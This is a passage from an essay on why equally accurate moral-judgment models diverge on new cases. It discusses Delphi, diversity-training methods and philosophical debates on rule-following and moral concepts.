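Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) ran the closest study with retrained copies, *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. It concerns whether a text is toxic, which also depends on human opinion. They fine-tuned a language model 40 times with different random seeds and kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as an existing classifier. At least two copies disagreed on 34% of the texts tested, and a typical pair disagreed on 8.3%. The second figure is fairer to compare with human disagreement, because the first grows with the number of copies.

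The researchers divided the texts with several human labels into those on which the annotators were unanimous and those on which at least one dissented. The copies disagreed more on the texts that divided the annotators, although their training had given them no information about this disagreement. They also disagreed, often considerably, on texts that every annotator had labelled the same way. Some of these texts may be harder than they seem, since a few annotators can all agree on a text that is unclear.

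Gomez and colleagues also tested the copies on datasets the copies had not been trained on. The existing classifier was 83% accurate on the familiar dataset and between 58% and 68% accurate on three others. The copies' disagreement rose much less than the classifier's errors, from 6.8% to between 8.4% and 8.7%. If the copies' accuracy fell by a similar amount, they must have made most of their new mistakes on the same examples. Different datasets may define toxicity differently, in which case all the copies would be wrong by the new standard for the same reason.

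Researchers could add a human comparison to the seed experiment on moral cases with little extra work. The 50 or so people who judge the new cases could also judge some ordinary ones, which would show whether people are as accurate as the models. They could judge the new cases again a week later to help separate lasting disagreements between people from changes of mind. A few factual questions about each story would identify people who had misread it.

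### Does model disagreement mirror human disagreement?

On one reading, models disagree because the human concept of wrongness does not settle some cases. Even a model that had learned the concept perfectly would have nothing more to learn about these cases, so we should expect equally good models to differ on them. This fits the toxicity experiment, where models disagreed more often on texts that divided people. It also fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who found that unstable verdicts cluster near the boundaries between verdicts.

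Research on other kinds of text supports the same reading. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders and reports that the models disagreed with each other more on texts that divided the coders. The models also matched people less often on these texts. In the studies with more reliable coding, a model matched a held-out human coder's label about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. This drop is weaker evidence than the disagreement among models, because agreement with one person necessarily falls where people disagree. When people split 60/40, even the best fixed answer matches a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time.

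Model disagreement may instead exceed human disagreement or fall on the wrong cases. Conflicting verdicts on texts that every annotator judged alike are evidence of excess. The opposite error, in which models agree where people are divided, is also common in image recognition. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), eight models gave conflicting labels to only 21.6% of the images that divided annotators in one dataset, and to 53.5% in another. Russo and colleagues' models likewise tended to favour one verdict where commenters split, and they drew on a narrower range of reasons. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

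Each reading can be right about different cases. Disagreement over the son's lie may reflect a real division in moral opinion, but if models disagree over surgery, at least one has missed a distinction that people make. There is better evidence that current language models agree too much on disputed moral cases than that they disagree too much on clear ones. The evidence of excessive disagreement comes mainly from smaller classifiers and from judgments of toxicity.

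## Attempts to narrow the range of models that fit the data

If two equally accurate models disagree about surgery, a developer can't use their test scores to choose between them. The developer needs other information, such as labels for the missing kind of case, rules written by the development team, or a person's rulings on disputed cases. Researchers have tried versions of each, though much of the work concerns images. The main question for each attempt is whether the new information was already present in people's judgments or came from the designers.

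### More judgments, and judgments on neglected subjects

Collecting more of the same data does little for unfamiliar cases. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on different amounts of the Norm Bank. It reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training examples (about 1,400) and 93.2% with the full set. The thousandfold increase in data roughly halved the errors on familiar cases, which lowered the maximum disagreement between two equally accurate models from about 26% to 14%. But more judgments about everyday matters like phone calls and lawnmowers contain no information about whether creating jobs could excuse a genocide.

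For Delphi+, the developers selected 78,131 questions that visitors had asked the public demonstration, looking for subjects that the Norm Bank had neglected. These included about 13,000 questions on gender, 16,000 on race and 30,000 on other social identities. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The developers added the resulting 200,000 question-answer pairs to the training data, keeping conflicting answers where annotators disagreed. Annotators who see an answer first may let a doubtful one stand, so these labels are probably closer to Delphi's answers than labels written without seeing them would have been.

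The developers then tested both models on human rights. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, which gave 8,094 prompts such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted any answer that disagreed as an error. A second version of each prompt used "should have" instead of "have". The table gives the error rates that Jiang and colleagues published, with the number of prompts each rate implies.

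| Prompts | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| All, "have" wording | 1.30% (105) | 0.68% (55) |
| All, "should have" wording | 0.19% (15) | 0.14% (11) |
| Socio-economic status, "have" wording | 6.07% (30) | 2.02% (10) |
| Country of origin, "have" wording | 1.81% (46) | 1.10% (28) |
| Race and ethnicity, "have" wording | 0.63% (5) | 0.13% (1) |
| Disability, "have" wording | 0.39% (4) | 0.39% (4) |
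| Religion, "have" wording | 0.22% (1) | 0.44% (2) |

Most of the improvement was on poverty and nationality. Delphi had made no errors about gender, so the 13,000 questions on gender could not improve its score there. With the "should have" wording, errors fell from about 15 to 11, less than the halving that the 2025 paper's rounded figures (0.2% and 0.1%) suggest.

Adding "should" to the prompts cut Delphi's errors from 105 to 15, while the 200,000 new labels cut them to 55. Some of the original errors may not have been moral errors. For example, a model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be describing the situation there rather than saying what it should be.

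Norm Bank accuracy did not reflect this improvement. Both models scored 98.0% on accept-or-reject statements, the format of the human-rights test, yet they give different verdicts on at least 50 of the human-rights statements. The pair does not prove that Delphi's original pipeline was underspecified, because one model was trained on extra data. The developers' significance test accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not in training, and retraining Delphi with a new random seed might also have changed some of the 105 errors.

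Annotators supplied the corrected verdicts, so to that extent Delphi+ learned opinions that people already held. The designers, however, chose which subjects to ask about. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe the method as data-driven but close to imposing a principle from above.

Training on judgments about one moral subject can also improve predictions about another. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi and the original T5 on 100 examples from the utilitarian part of ETHICS, which the Norm Bank does not include. Delphi scored 84.9% on the ordinary test and 76.0% on the Hard Test, while T5 scored 82.8% and 70.4%, so Delphi's lead grew from 2.1 points to 5.6. Delphi's earlier training evidently helped more with difficult comparisons than the ordinary scores suggest, although both tests cover the same everyday subjects.

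### Adding rules to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid system that combines Delphi's verdicts with written moral rules. Without the rules, Delphi classified one of their examples, "mass genocide for greater good", as neutral.

The system first uses GPT-3 to paraphrase the description, for example as "mass genocide in the name of the greater good", and filters out paraphrases that change the meaning. A parser splits the description into its main act, "mass genocide", and the remainder, "achieve a greater good". Delphi then judges the original, each paraphrase and each part.

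The rules come next. The developers based them on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Applying a rule requires knowing whether an event involves killing or pain, which the text may not mention. A separate model called COMET therefore generates likely causes, effects and intentions, and the system counts the morally important terms in them. One rule classes a killing as neutral if the signs that it protects someone are stronger than the signs of killing.

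All these judgments become nodes in a graph. The system links two nodes if they clash logically, for instance if Delphi gives different verdicts on two paraphrases of the same event. A solver then decides which judgments to keep by maximising

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *xᵢⱼ*, where *xᵢⱼ* ≤ 2 − *xᵢ* − *xⱼ*

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the solver keeps judgment *i* and 0 if it drops it, and *wᵢ* is that judgment's weight. The second sum runs over the clashing pairs. Each *xᵢⱼ* is 0 or 1, and it can be 1 only if the solver drops at least one judgment of the pair, so each remaining clash lowers the score by one point. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts of the rules have a weight of 1. Dropping a verdict with a weight of 3 therefore raises the score only if it removes more than three clashes. The final answer is the majority verdict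 among the remaining judgments.

In the genocide example, Delphi gave negative verdicts on both paraphrases and the bare phrase "mass genocide", and the act was also wrong under the rules, so the final verdict was negative. Part of the correction therefore came from Delphi itself, since its verdict on the original wording was inconsistent with its verdicts on other wordings of the same act.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on strongly charged questions from the public demonstration that were difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% less accurate on a sample of the Norm Bank. The developers reasonably consider this a good trade-off, but a developer who selected models by held-out accuracy would have rejected the hybrid.

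It is debatable whether the rules add anything to people's existing concept of wrongness. Gert meant his principles to describe the morality that most thoughtful people already use, so a faithful version of them would make that concept explicit. But Jiang and colleagues write that other rules could replace them, and they chose the weights by trying them on development data. These choices matter for surgery, for example, because a rule against causing pain counts against every operation. The system will accept surgery only if Delphi's own verdicts outweigh the rule or if somebody who already knows the answer missing from the labelled data has written an exception for consent.

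### Training models to differ

Another approach is to find several rules that fit the data before choosing one. Retraining with new random seeds often isn't enough to find them, because every copy may learn the same easy rule.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several image classifiers together and penalised them for relying on the same features. A model's input gradient for an image lists how strongly its output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The penalty for two models is cos² θ, where θ is the angle between their gradients. It is 1 if both respond to the same changes and 0 if the gradients are at right angles.

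This penalty alone produced models that differed in useless ways, for example by relying on different single pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a constraint that keeps the models sensitive to the kinds of variation found in natural images. They estimated this variation from unlabelled examples.

The method was tested on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten 0 or 1, a 0 or 1 from a house number, a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. In training, all four pictures matched the label, so a model could rely on any of them. In each of four tests, only one picture still matched.

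| Picture that still matches the label | Ordinary training | Best of 8 varied models, after fine-tuning | Training on the test's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Car or truck | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training produced a model that used only the handwritten digit. Together, the varied models learned to use all four pictures, including the clothes. However, the middle column shows the result of whichever model did best on each test, and nobody could have identified that model from the training data. Teney and colleagues state that somebody must still choose a model, using new labels, expert knowledge or an inspection of what each model responds to.

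Moral rules overlap more than the four pictures do. Suppose a network represents the harm in a case by one number and the lack of consent by another. For an injury without consent, the harm rule's verdict responds only to the first number, while the consent rule's verdict responds to both. If it responds to them equally, the gradients are 45 degrees apart and the penalty is 0.5. Two copies of the harm rule would have a penalty of 1, so the method would favour finding the consent rule. But it would more strongly favour a model that used only consent, if such a model could fit the labels. Teney and colleagues relax the penalty after the initial training and can merge the features of several models, which might recover a rule that needs both facts.

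### Labelling the cases on which the models disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, combined varied training with a method for choosing. They gave a single network several output layers, called heads, each of which produces its own verdict. Every head must fit the labelled data. On unlabelled examples of the new kind, the training program also penalises each pair of heads for their mutual information:

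*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often one head gives verdict *a* while the other gives *b*, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are how often each head gives its verdict overall. The value is 0 if the verdicts are statistically independent. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work as well, because a head that always contradicts another relies on the same features.

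In the consent example, a developer might have 100 unlabelled cases: 25 injuries with consent, 25 without, and 50 harmless acts. Two heads that both follow the harm rule have a mutual information of 0.69. If one follows the harm rule and the other the consent rule, it falls to 0.22, so training favours this pair. The developer then ranks the cases by how much the heads disagree, and the 25 consensual injuries rank highest. If people label one of them, such as an operation, as acceptable, the developer keeps the consent head.

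A single label could be a misclick, but taking the majority label from a few annotators is enough to guard against this. If five annotators each independently err 10% of the time, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

In one of Lee and colleagues' image tasks, one label was enough to pick the better head. In another task, every water bird in the training data appeared against water and every land bird against land, so a model could classify the background instead of the bird. The researchers measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest. Their method reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for the combined predictions of two ordinary networks. Using the new labels to choose between the two ordinary networks raised the score only to 36.0%, because labels help to choose the right rule only if one of the candidates has learned it.

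The method was less successful on photographs of faces, where it reached 55.0% accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. A rival method reached 81.1%, but only when its developers tuned it with labels that identified the groups. Neither Lee's team nor Teney's tested moral judgments.

For moral cases, the developer's choice of unlabelled examples would be critical. The examples would have to go beyond surgery, boxing and tattooing to expose a harm rule with exceptions for just those three. Training for diversity may also find accidental rules. If every labelled injury happened in anger, one head might learn "wrong if somebody is angry", which differs from the harm rule more than the consent rule does. People would quickly reject the anger rule if they saw its verdicts on calm assaults and angry but harmless quarrels, so the unlabelled examples must include both.

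### Armstrong's proposal

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the company Aligned AI, treats the problem as one of extending a concept beyond the situations that defined it, which he calls "concept extrapolation". In one of his examples, every smiling face in a set of photographs has the word "happy" printed on it, and every unhappy face has the word "sad". A classifier could learn to recognise either the expression or the word. Armstrong proposes that when the two don't match in new photographs, the system should detect this, form both candidate concepts, and then either ask people which one they meant or act cautiously.

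Caution is hard to define for moral verdicts because designers have to decide whether it is worse to wrongly condemn an act or to wrongly permit one. If a system avoids everything that any candidate rule condemns, a rule against harm makes it advise against every operation, and people could die as a result. If it accepts whatever any candidate accepts, it may permit a duel to the death.

Asking people works well for the photographs because the designers had expressions in mind all along. Similarly, it works for surgery because nearly everyone already accepts surgery, and asking only adds that judgment to the data. But people may split 60 to 40 over the son who lies to his dying mother. A label would then record either a decision to follow the majority or the view of whoever happened to answer.

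### Referring disputed cases to people

A developer can also keep several models as an ensemble, use the verdicts they agree on, and refer the other cases to people. Letting the models vote instead makes the verdict more repeatable but hides their disagreement. If 60% of retrained copies condemn an act, two single copies would disagree about it 48% of the time. Two separately trained ensembles of 25 copies, each deciding by majority, would disagree 26% of the time, and two ensembles of 101 copies would disagree about 4% of the time.

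Referring cases to people when models disagree helps only if the models make different mistakes, and the leading models in Machidon and colleagues' comparison often made the same ones. If people decided every case on which two of these models disagreed, and always gave the majority's verdict, departures from the majority would fall only from about 11.4% to 7%, because the cases that both models get wrong would not be referred. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar limit with reward models. Combining them reduced the problem of bad answers receiving high scores but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors.

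Varied training should catch more of these shared errors, but it will also take more of reviewers' time. Models trained to disagree will sometimes do so on cases that nobody finds difficult. A flag on such a case means only that the labelled data fit more than one verdict, and the reviewer may settle it immediately.

Each answer can be added to the training data, but the number of answers is always finite. Twenty answers of "wrong" or "acceptable" can distinguish at most 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of verdicts, while 100 new cases allow 2¹⁰⁰. It is always possible to find a rival rule that fits every label so far.

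In practice, a developer only has to choose among the rules that networks learn. Lee and colleagues derive a bound in which the number of labels needed depends only on the number of heads and on how much better the best head is than the next best. Teney and colleagues also trained varied models to detect tumours in images from hospitals absent from the training data. Fewer than 1,000 labelled images from a new hospital were enough to predict the models' accuracy on the rest of its images almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9987. But the best model at one new hospital was usually not the best at another. A few hundred labels on medical operations might therefore identify a predictor that judges operations well, yet be a poor guide to how well it judges lies.

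## What divergence shows about whether a model has a determinate moral concept

A developer retrains a moral judgment predictor and gets two copies with the same held-out accuracy. One condemns nearly every surgical operation, and the other accepts nearly all of them. It is tempting to conclude that neither copy has learned what "wrong" means. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Two models fit people's recorded judgments equally well.
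2. They give different verdicts on some new cases.
3. Two models that shared a determinate moral concept would agree on those cases.
4. Nothing in the data or the training marks either model as the one that has the concept.

Therefore, neither model has acquired a determinate moral concept.

### Testing the premises

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Retrained language models that score nearly the same on ordinary sentences do diverge on unusual ones, though nobody appears to have tested this with moral verdicts. "Equally well" is also only roughly true of real predictors. Two copies that each misjudge 7% of familiar cases may misjudge different ones, so the labels would count against each copy on different cases. The argument applies most clearly to the harm rule and the consent rule, which both match every label in a dataset without consensual injuries.

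Premise 3 is false as it stands. Two people who share the concept of harm can disagree about a light shove, because the concept leaves borderline cases open. They can also disagree because one of them gets the facts wrong, as GPT-4 did with the poke in the eye, or makes a careless mistake, such as overlooking a "not".

The premise is still false when restricted to clear cases that are correctly understood and carefully judged. A concept can determine a correct answer that is hard to find. Someone with a determinate concept of primes can still call 91 prime because they missed that it is 7 times 13.

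Moral disagreements can survive extensive reflection. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) discusses a dispute between the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick. Nozick held that governments may not fund welfare or public schools, even if private charity then failed to prevent mass illiteracy. Putnam thought this absolute view of property rights was counterintuitive and poorly supported. Both had thought their positions through, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that further reflection would have led the two men to agree. Few people would infer that either man lacked the concept of moral permissibility.

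Premise 4 is true if "the data" means only the labels. A developer can also examine the pretraining text, the models' verdicts on other new cases, or labels collected later. Even if none of this identified the better model, that would be a limit on what the developer could find out. Two pupils might have the same lesson on the word "red", after which one calls a brick red and the other applies the word only to shiny things. The first pupil has the right concept, even though nothing in the lesson favoured that use of the word. A model could likewise acquire the consent rule through a lucky random seed.

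The conclusion would be too strong even if all four premises were true. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that the two models do not share one determinate concept, but each model could still have its own. The argument supports only the claim that the labels, which record people's judgments, did not by themselves fix a single concept that every well-fitting model acquires.

### Errors, rival concepts or no concept

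The disagreement over surgery has at least three possible explanations. Both copies may have the same concept of wrongness, which one of them misapplies to surgery. They may have different concepts, such as harm and harm without consent, each with settled boundaries. Or at least one copy may have no settled boundary in this area, so its verdict depends on incidental features of the text. Each explanation predicts different results in further tests.

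| Observation | One concept, applied with errors | Two determinate concepts | No determinate concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the models differ | Mostly scattered cases, or cases with a common source of confusion | A recognisable kind of case, such as consensual injury | Cases with no moral feature in common |
| Verdicts on a reworded case | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Often changed |
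| Response to a correction | The mistaken model changes its verdict and similar ones | Each model keeps its verdict if it already had the facts | Changes bear little relation to the reason given |

A researcher could check the first two rows by describing 40 consensual injuries in five wordings each. Suppose a model follows the consent rule but misapplies it on 7% of texts. In any one wording, it would classify about 3 of the 40 injuries as morally wrong. A model that followed the harm rule with the same error rate would classify about 37 as wrong. If the errors were independent, each model would give the same verdict in all five wordings on about 28 of the 40 cases. A model whose verdicts on these cases were coin tosses would classify about 20 as wrong in each wording, and would give the same verdict in all five on only two or three.

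The BERT model trained on ETHICS reversed its verdict on sterilisation advice when the woman's name changed, which is hard to reconcile with a settled concept. In the comparison of ten current models, those that consistently disagreed with the others seem more likely to have settled concepts with different boundaries.

However, an error can be systematic too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who always forgets to carry, and so adds 19 and 19 and gets 28. We would still say that she means addition and does it badly. Counting out two piles of 19 would presumably persuade her that 28 was wrong, whereas someone who meant a different operation, "addition without carrying", would see nothing to correct. So a consistent pattern of condemning surgery does not by itself show that a model has a different concept, and the model's response to correction is stronger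 evidence than the pattern.

Correction is difficult to test in language models because they accept corrections too easily, as Kim and Flanigan's experiment showed. A useful test would therefore mix good corrections with bad ones. A chatbot that overlooked the patient's consent should change its verdict when someone points out the consent, but not when someone merely reports that most respondents disagree.

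Even if a model outputs only a label, a developer can retrain it on a single corrected case and see which other verdicts change. If correcting the label on one operation also changes the verdicts on ear piercing and bone-marrow donation, while stabbing is still judged wrong, the model probably already represented something like consent. If only the verdicts on operations change, the model has learned an exception for operations. This evidence about the original model is indirect, because retraining produces a new one.

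### Why full agreement would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic

Kripke's sceptic asks what fact makes "plus" mean addition instead of "quus", and this challenge does not depend on divergence. Whatever fact gives a word its meaning must determine the correct answer in every possible case, and a record of agreement, however long, covers only some of them. Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that this is true of ordinary words as well as arithmetic. If someone means horse by "horse", there are infinitely many truths about what the word applies to, including any horses on Alpha Centauri.

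Appealing to a speaker's thoughts does not settle what their words mean, because Kripke's problem arises for thoughts too. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that Kripke had shown, at most, a problem about words, and that extending it to concepts would be far from trivial. Boghossian answers that the extension works. If people think in inner symbols, something has to fix what those symbols mean, and the sceptic can challenge the same candidates again, from past use to dispositions to conscious experience.

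The same reply applies to a network's internal activity. Suppose a linear probe finds a direction that separates every wrong act in a test from every permissible one. That direction also fits countless other rules that match wrongness on the tested cases but differ from it elsewhere. Finding it would help predict the model's next verdict, but would not answer the sceptic's question.

The sceptical argument applies to the annotators as much as to models, since the annotators' past judgments are also finite, so it cannot show that models in particular lack moral concepts. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". Anyone who accepts that people have determinate concepts must therefore think the sceptic's challenge has some answer, and can then ask whether that answer also covers models.

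Boghossian answers that facts about meaning are real but do not reduce to any other kind of fact. If so, no description of a model's weights and verdicts would describe its concepts, although it might still be evidence about them. Some philosophers hold that meaning is essentially normative, so facts about how someone will use a word never amount to facts about how she ought to use it. Others hold that meaning depends on a community's agreement, but Wright (1984) concludes that a community does no better than a lone speaker at securing objective meaning.

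### Dispositions

The most discussed direct answer to the sceptic is that dispositions fix meaning. On the simplest version, a person means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to give the sum, even for numbers she has never added before. The proposal suits trained networks rather well, because a network's weights fix the probability it gives to each verdict for every text it can process, including texts that nobody will ever write. If dispositions were enough, every predictor would have a fully determinate concept, and two copies that diverged would have different concepts.

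Kripke's objection from finitude is that a person has dispositions for only finitely many numbers. Some numbers are so long that she would die before reading them, so her dispositions fit both addition and a rule that differs from addition only for those numbers. Similarly, a classifier accepts texts only up to a certain length, so one that followed the consent rule on every text it could accept would also fit a rule that reverses the verdict on longer stories.

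The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend beyond anything that will happen. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though no glass will ever get there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian later objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas a person who added enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. The finitude problem is real, but it matters less in practice for moral verdicts, because the disputed cases about surgery and comforting lies can be described in a paragraph.

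Kripke's objection from error is much more damaging here. If a model's dispositions determine its concept, the model can never make a mistake, because whatever it is disposed to output is correct by that concept. Under the BERT classifier's concept of wrongness, it would matter whether the woman is called Lauren or Ruth. Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs would be correct by Delphi's concept.

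Jared Warren's 2020 proposal, which the encyclopedia also discusses, is meant to allow for mistakes. On his account, a person means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in normal situations, when she is clear-headed, not drunk or exhausted. "Stably" means that as she answers more questions, the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero. Critics reply that a clear-headed person might still mean some quus-like function and keep miscalculating it. It is hard to exclude every such possibility without adding that she means addition, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

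Moral judgment predictors fit Warren's account badly even if that objection fails. A network does not get drunk or tired, so no obvious set of abnormal conditions explains its errors. Distracting stories might count as abnormal, but many errors occur without them. And a model with fixed weights that misjudges 7% of a certain mix of cases will keep misjudging about 7% of that mix, so its ratio of wrong to right verdicts settles near 0.075 instead of approaching zero. By analogy with Warren's standard for addition, such a model is not stably disposed to give people's verdicts even on familiar cases.

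Kripke also considers a machine whose workings embody addition. A machine can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer built it to do. Delphi's designers built it to predict people's verdicts, so its answer about genocide is an error by their standard. But the same standard would apply to a printed list of cases and verdicts, and a list has no concepts. So the designers' purpose can make a verdict incorrect without giving the model a determinate moral concept.

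### Natural candidates for reference

David Lewis suggested in 1983 that some properties are better candidates for reference than others. Green things resemble one another more than "grue" things do, where a thing is grue if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Green is therefore a more natural property, and the word "green" refers to it even though a speaker's use so far fits both. Addition is likewise a better candidate than quaddition, which Lewis called "worse by a disjunction" because it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones.

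More of a model's verdicts can count as mistakes if naturalness helps determine its concept than if its dispositions alone do. The verdicts of the model that condemned 3 of 40 consensual injuries fit the consent rule with three mistakes. They also fit a rule that forbids harm without consent plus those three acts, with no mistakes. Lewis's principle favours the consent rule because the alternative adds an arbitrary list of acts. For a model that condemned 37 of the 40, it would favour the harm rule. The two models would then have different determinate concepts, and each would sometimes misapply its own. But Lewis's view leaves open how many mistakes an interpretation may tolerate for the sake of naturalness, and a model that condemned 20 of the 40 might have no best interpretation.

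The principle also helps little when two serious moral rules compete. The harm-based and objection-based rules about deception are not patchworks like quaddition, and neither seems clearly more natural than the other, so naturalness does not settle the verdict on the son's lie to his dying mother. Boghossian has a related doubt about arithmetic, because he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Moral properties may be just as hard to rank by naturalness.

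A different objection to Lewis is weaker for models than for people. People usually know what they mean by a word like "plus" without working it out from their past behaviour or consulting a theory of natural properties. According to the objection, this knowledge would be a mystery if naturalness fixed meaning. But nobody credits a classifier with special knowledge of what its labels mean, so there is no such knowledge to explain in its case.

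Training won't necessarily find natural properties just because they are the best candidates for reference. Naturalness, for Lewis, is an objective feature of properties, but what a neural network learns depends on its own inductive bias, which often favours simple associations between words and labels. A moral classifier could learn to detect "mentions blood" rather than "harms someone without consent", much as ordinary training on Teney and colleagues' collages favoured the handwritten digit.

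### Is there a pattern to learn?

These replies assume that wrong acts have something in common that a learner could pick up. John McDowell doubted this for some moral concepts in a 1981 paper, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". He was arguing against the view that a word such as "courageous" combines a plain description with an expression of approval. As Blomberg (2007) reconstructs the argument in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, if the description could be separated from the approval, an outsider could learn the description alone. She could then predict when a community would call a new act courageous without sharing its admiration for courage or even trying to understand that admiration.

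McDowell asks whether an outsider could plausibly always do this. He thinks the acts a community calls courageous may form a group only from the point of view of people who care about courage. Described neutrally, they might be an endless list of unrelated acts. Philosophers call such a concept "shapeless".

R. M. Hare, one of the philosophers McDowell had in mind, wrote that a hard-bitten person who does not value kindness can still recognise the qualities that others call kind. If a new person had very similar qualities, the hard-bitten person could predict that others would call them kind too. Blomberg thinks this misses the point, because Hare assumes that the qualities are similar in a way the outsider can see. But Blomberg also finds McDowell's argument remarkably weak, because it relies on a contestable intuition about what the outsider could do, and because several modern versions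 of the view it attacks can avoid its conclusion.

A moral judgment predictor's success or failure on new kinds of case would not show whether McDowell is right. The predictor resembles his outsider, and in one part of ETHICS it has the outsider's task of deciding whether a trait such as courage fits what a person did. But an outsider in McDowell's sense would have to learn from neutral descriptions and labels alone. Success would not refute him, because pretrained models have also processed a vast amount of text in which people explain why they admire courage, which gives them access to the community's point of view as well as its verdicts. Failure could be due to training data that lacks the relevant cases, so it would not vindicate him either.

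In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern. They start from the way our moral judgment of an act changes as we learn more descriptive facts about it. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we judge it wrong again.

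*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* discusses the objection that shapelessness violates a platitude, that words apply to things because of how those things are. If nothing in the nature of wrong acts makes them alike, it seems mysterious that "wrong" applies to all of them. The paper argues that this objection is less compelling than it first appears, but doesn't claim to prove that moral concepts are shapeless.

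The platitude seems compatible with the lack of a compact pattern. It requires that two acts exactly alike in every descriptive respect receive the same verdict. An infinite list of acts, each with its own verdict, would meet that requirement even if the list had no order. But people learn "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones, such as spreading fake news, which is stronger evidence against shapelessness. They must be picking up something that applies to new cases, though it may include shared concerns as well as shared descriptions.

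A pattern also doesn't have to be short enough to write down, because a network with billions of weights can represent regularities that no philosopher could state. If a network matched careful human judges on every new kind of case anyone tried, that would be good evidence for a learnable pattern, whatever the pattern was. Divergence between today's predictors is poor evidence against such a pattern, since two models can fail to learn it in different ways. McDowell's doubt would gain more support if models kept diverging on each new kind of case that people find clear, no matter how many other kinds they had learned.

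Blomberg notes that even if a community had always applied a word to the same natural kind, an outsider could still mispredict its next use, because past use does not determine future use. Since Kripke's general sceptical puzzle about rules arises even when past use follows a real pattern, Blomberg thinks it should be kept separate from McDowell's argument about moral words.

### Do diverging models disagree?

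One copy outputs "wrong" for surgery and the other outputs "acceptable". If the first has the concept of harm and the second has the concept of harm without consent, it is unclear whether they contradict each other. Both outputs may be true if "wrong" means "harmful" for the first copy and "harmful without consent" for the second.

Horgan and Timmons explored this problem with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts Putnam's story of a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. People there call it "water", but their word refers to their own liquid and ours to H₂O. Some moral realists, including Richard Boyd, say moral words work similarly. On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word.

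In the 1996 version of the argument, Horgan and Timmons replace the twin planet with a race of Martians. After ideal reflection, all humans would accept a theory that judges acts by their consequences, while all Martians would accept one based on duties. Different properties regulate the two groups' use of moral words, so on Boyd's theory "wrong" means different things to humans and Martians, just as "water" does on Earth and its twin. The theory therefore implies that a human who calls an act wrong and a Martian who denies it are not contradicting each other.

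Horgan and Timmons find this implausible, because they think humans and Martians who learned each other's languages and lived and traded together would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about what is right. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the theory builds one group's moral standards into the meaning of the word, and so treats real disagreements as misunderstandings.

Their diagnosis affects how we should interpret diverging models. If two models differ consistently over consensual injury, they seem to have different determinate concepts, but Horgan and Timmons would treat the corresponding difference between humans and Martians as two moral theories about the same thing. Testing the models on the 40 reworded injuries could not show which interpretation is right, because we would expect stable, systematic differences under either one.

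Disagreement is easier to explain between models that only predict people's moral judgments. If two copies of Delphi differ over surgery, they make conflicting predictions about how the same people would judge it, and asking those people would show which copy is mistaken. The copies disagree as two weather forecasts do, whatever concepts they have.

The question is harder when someone uses the outputs as moral advice. We are persuaded that the Martians share our concept because of the role that moral words play in their lives. They have institutions much like ours, and they would argue with us. A classifier that prints one of three labels has no institutions and doesn't argue. Its users face the conflict, since a hospital that consults both copies can't follow both when they disagree. General-purpose chatbots are more like the Martians because they can give reasons and respond to objections.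 But they learned from human text how moral arguments usually go, so two chatbots could debate surgery convincingly whether or not they shared a concept.

Getting models to endorse general truths about morality also does not settle whether they have a determinate moral concept. Horgan and Timmons consider a rival theory that moral words get their meaning from universally accepted platitudes, such as that one ought not, all things considered, to do what is wrong, all things considered. They reply that such platitudes are too thin to pick out a single property. The example above is compatible with both the harm rule and the consent rule. A chatbot that endorses it has correctly related "wrong" to "ought", which is some evidence of competence with the words, but has not shown where it draws the line between wrong and permissible acts.

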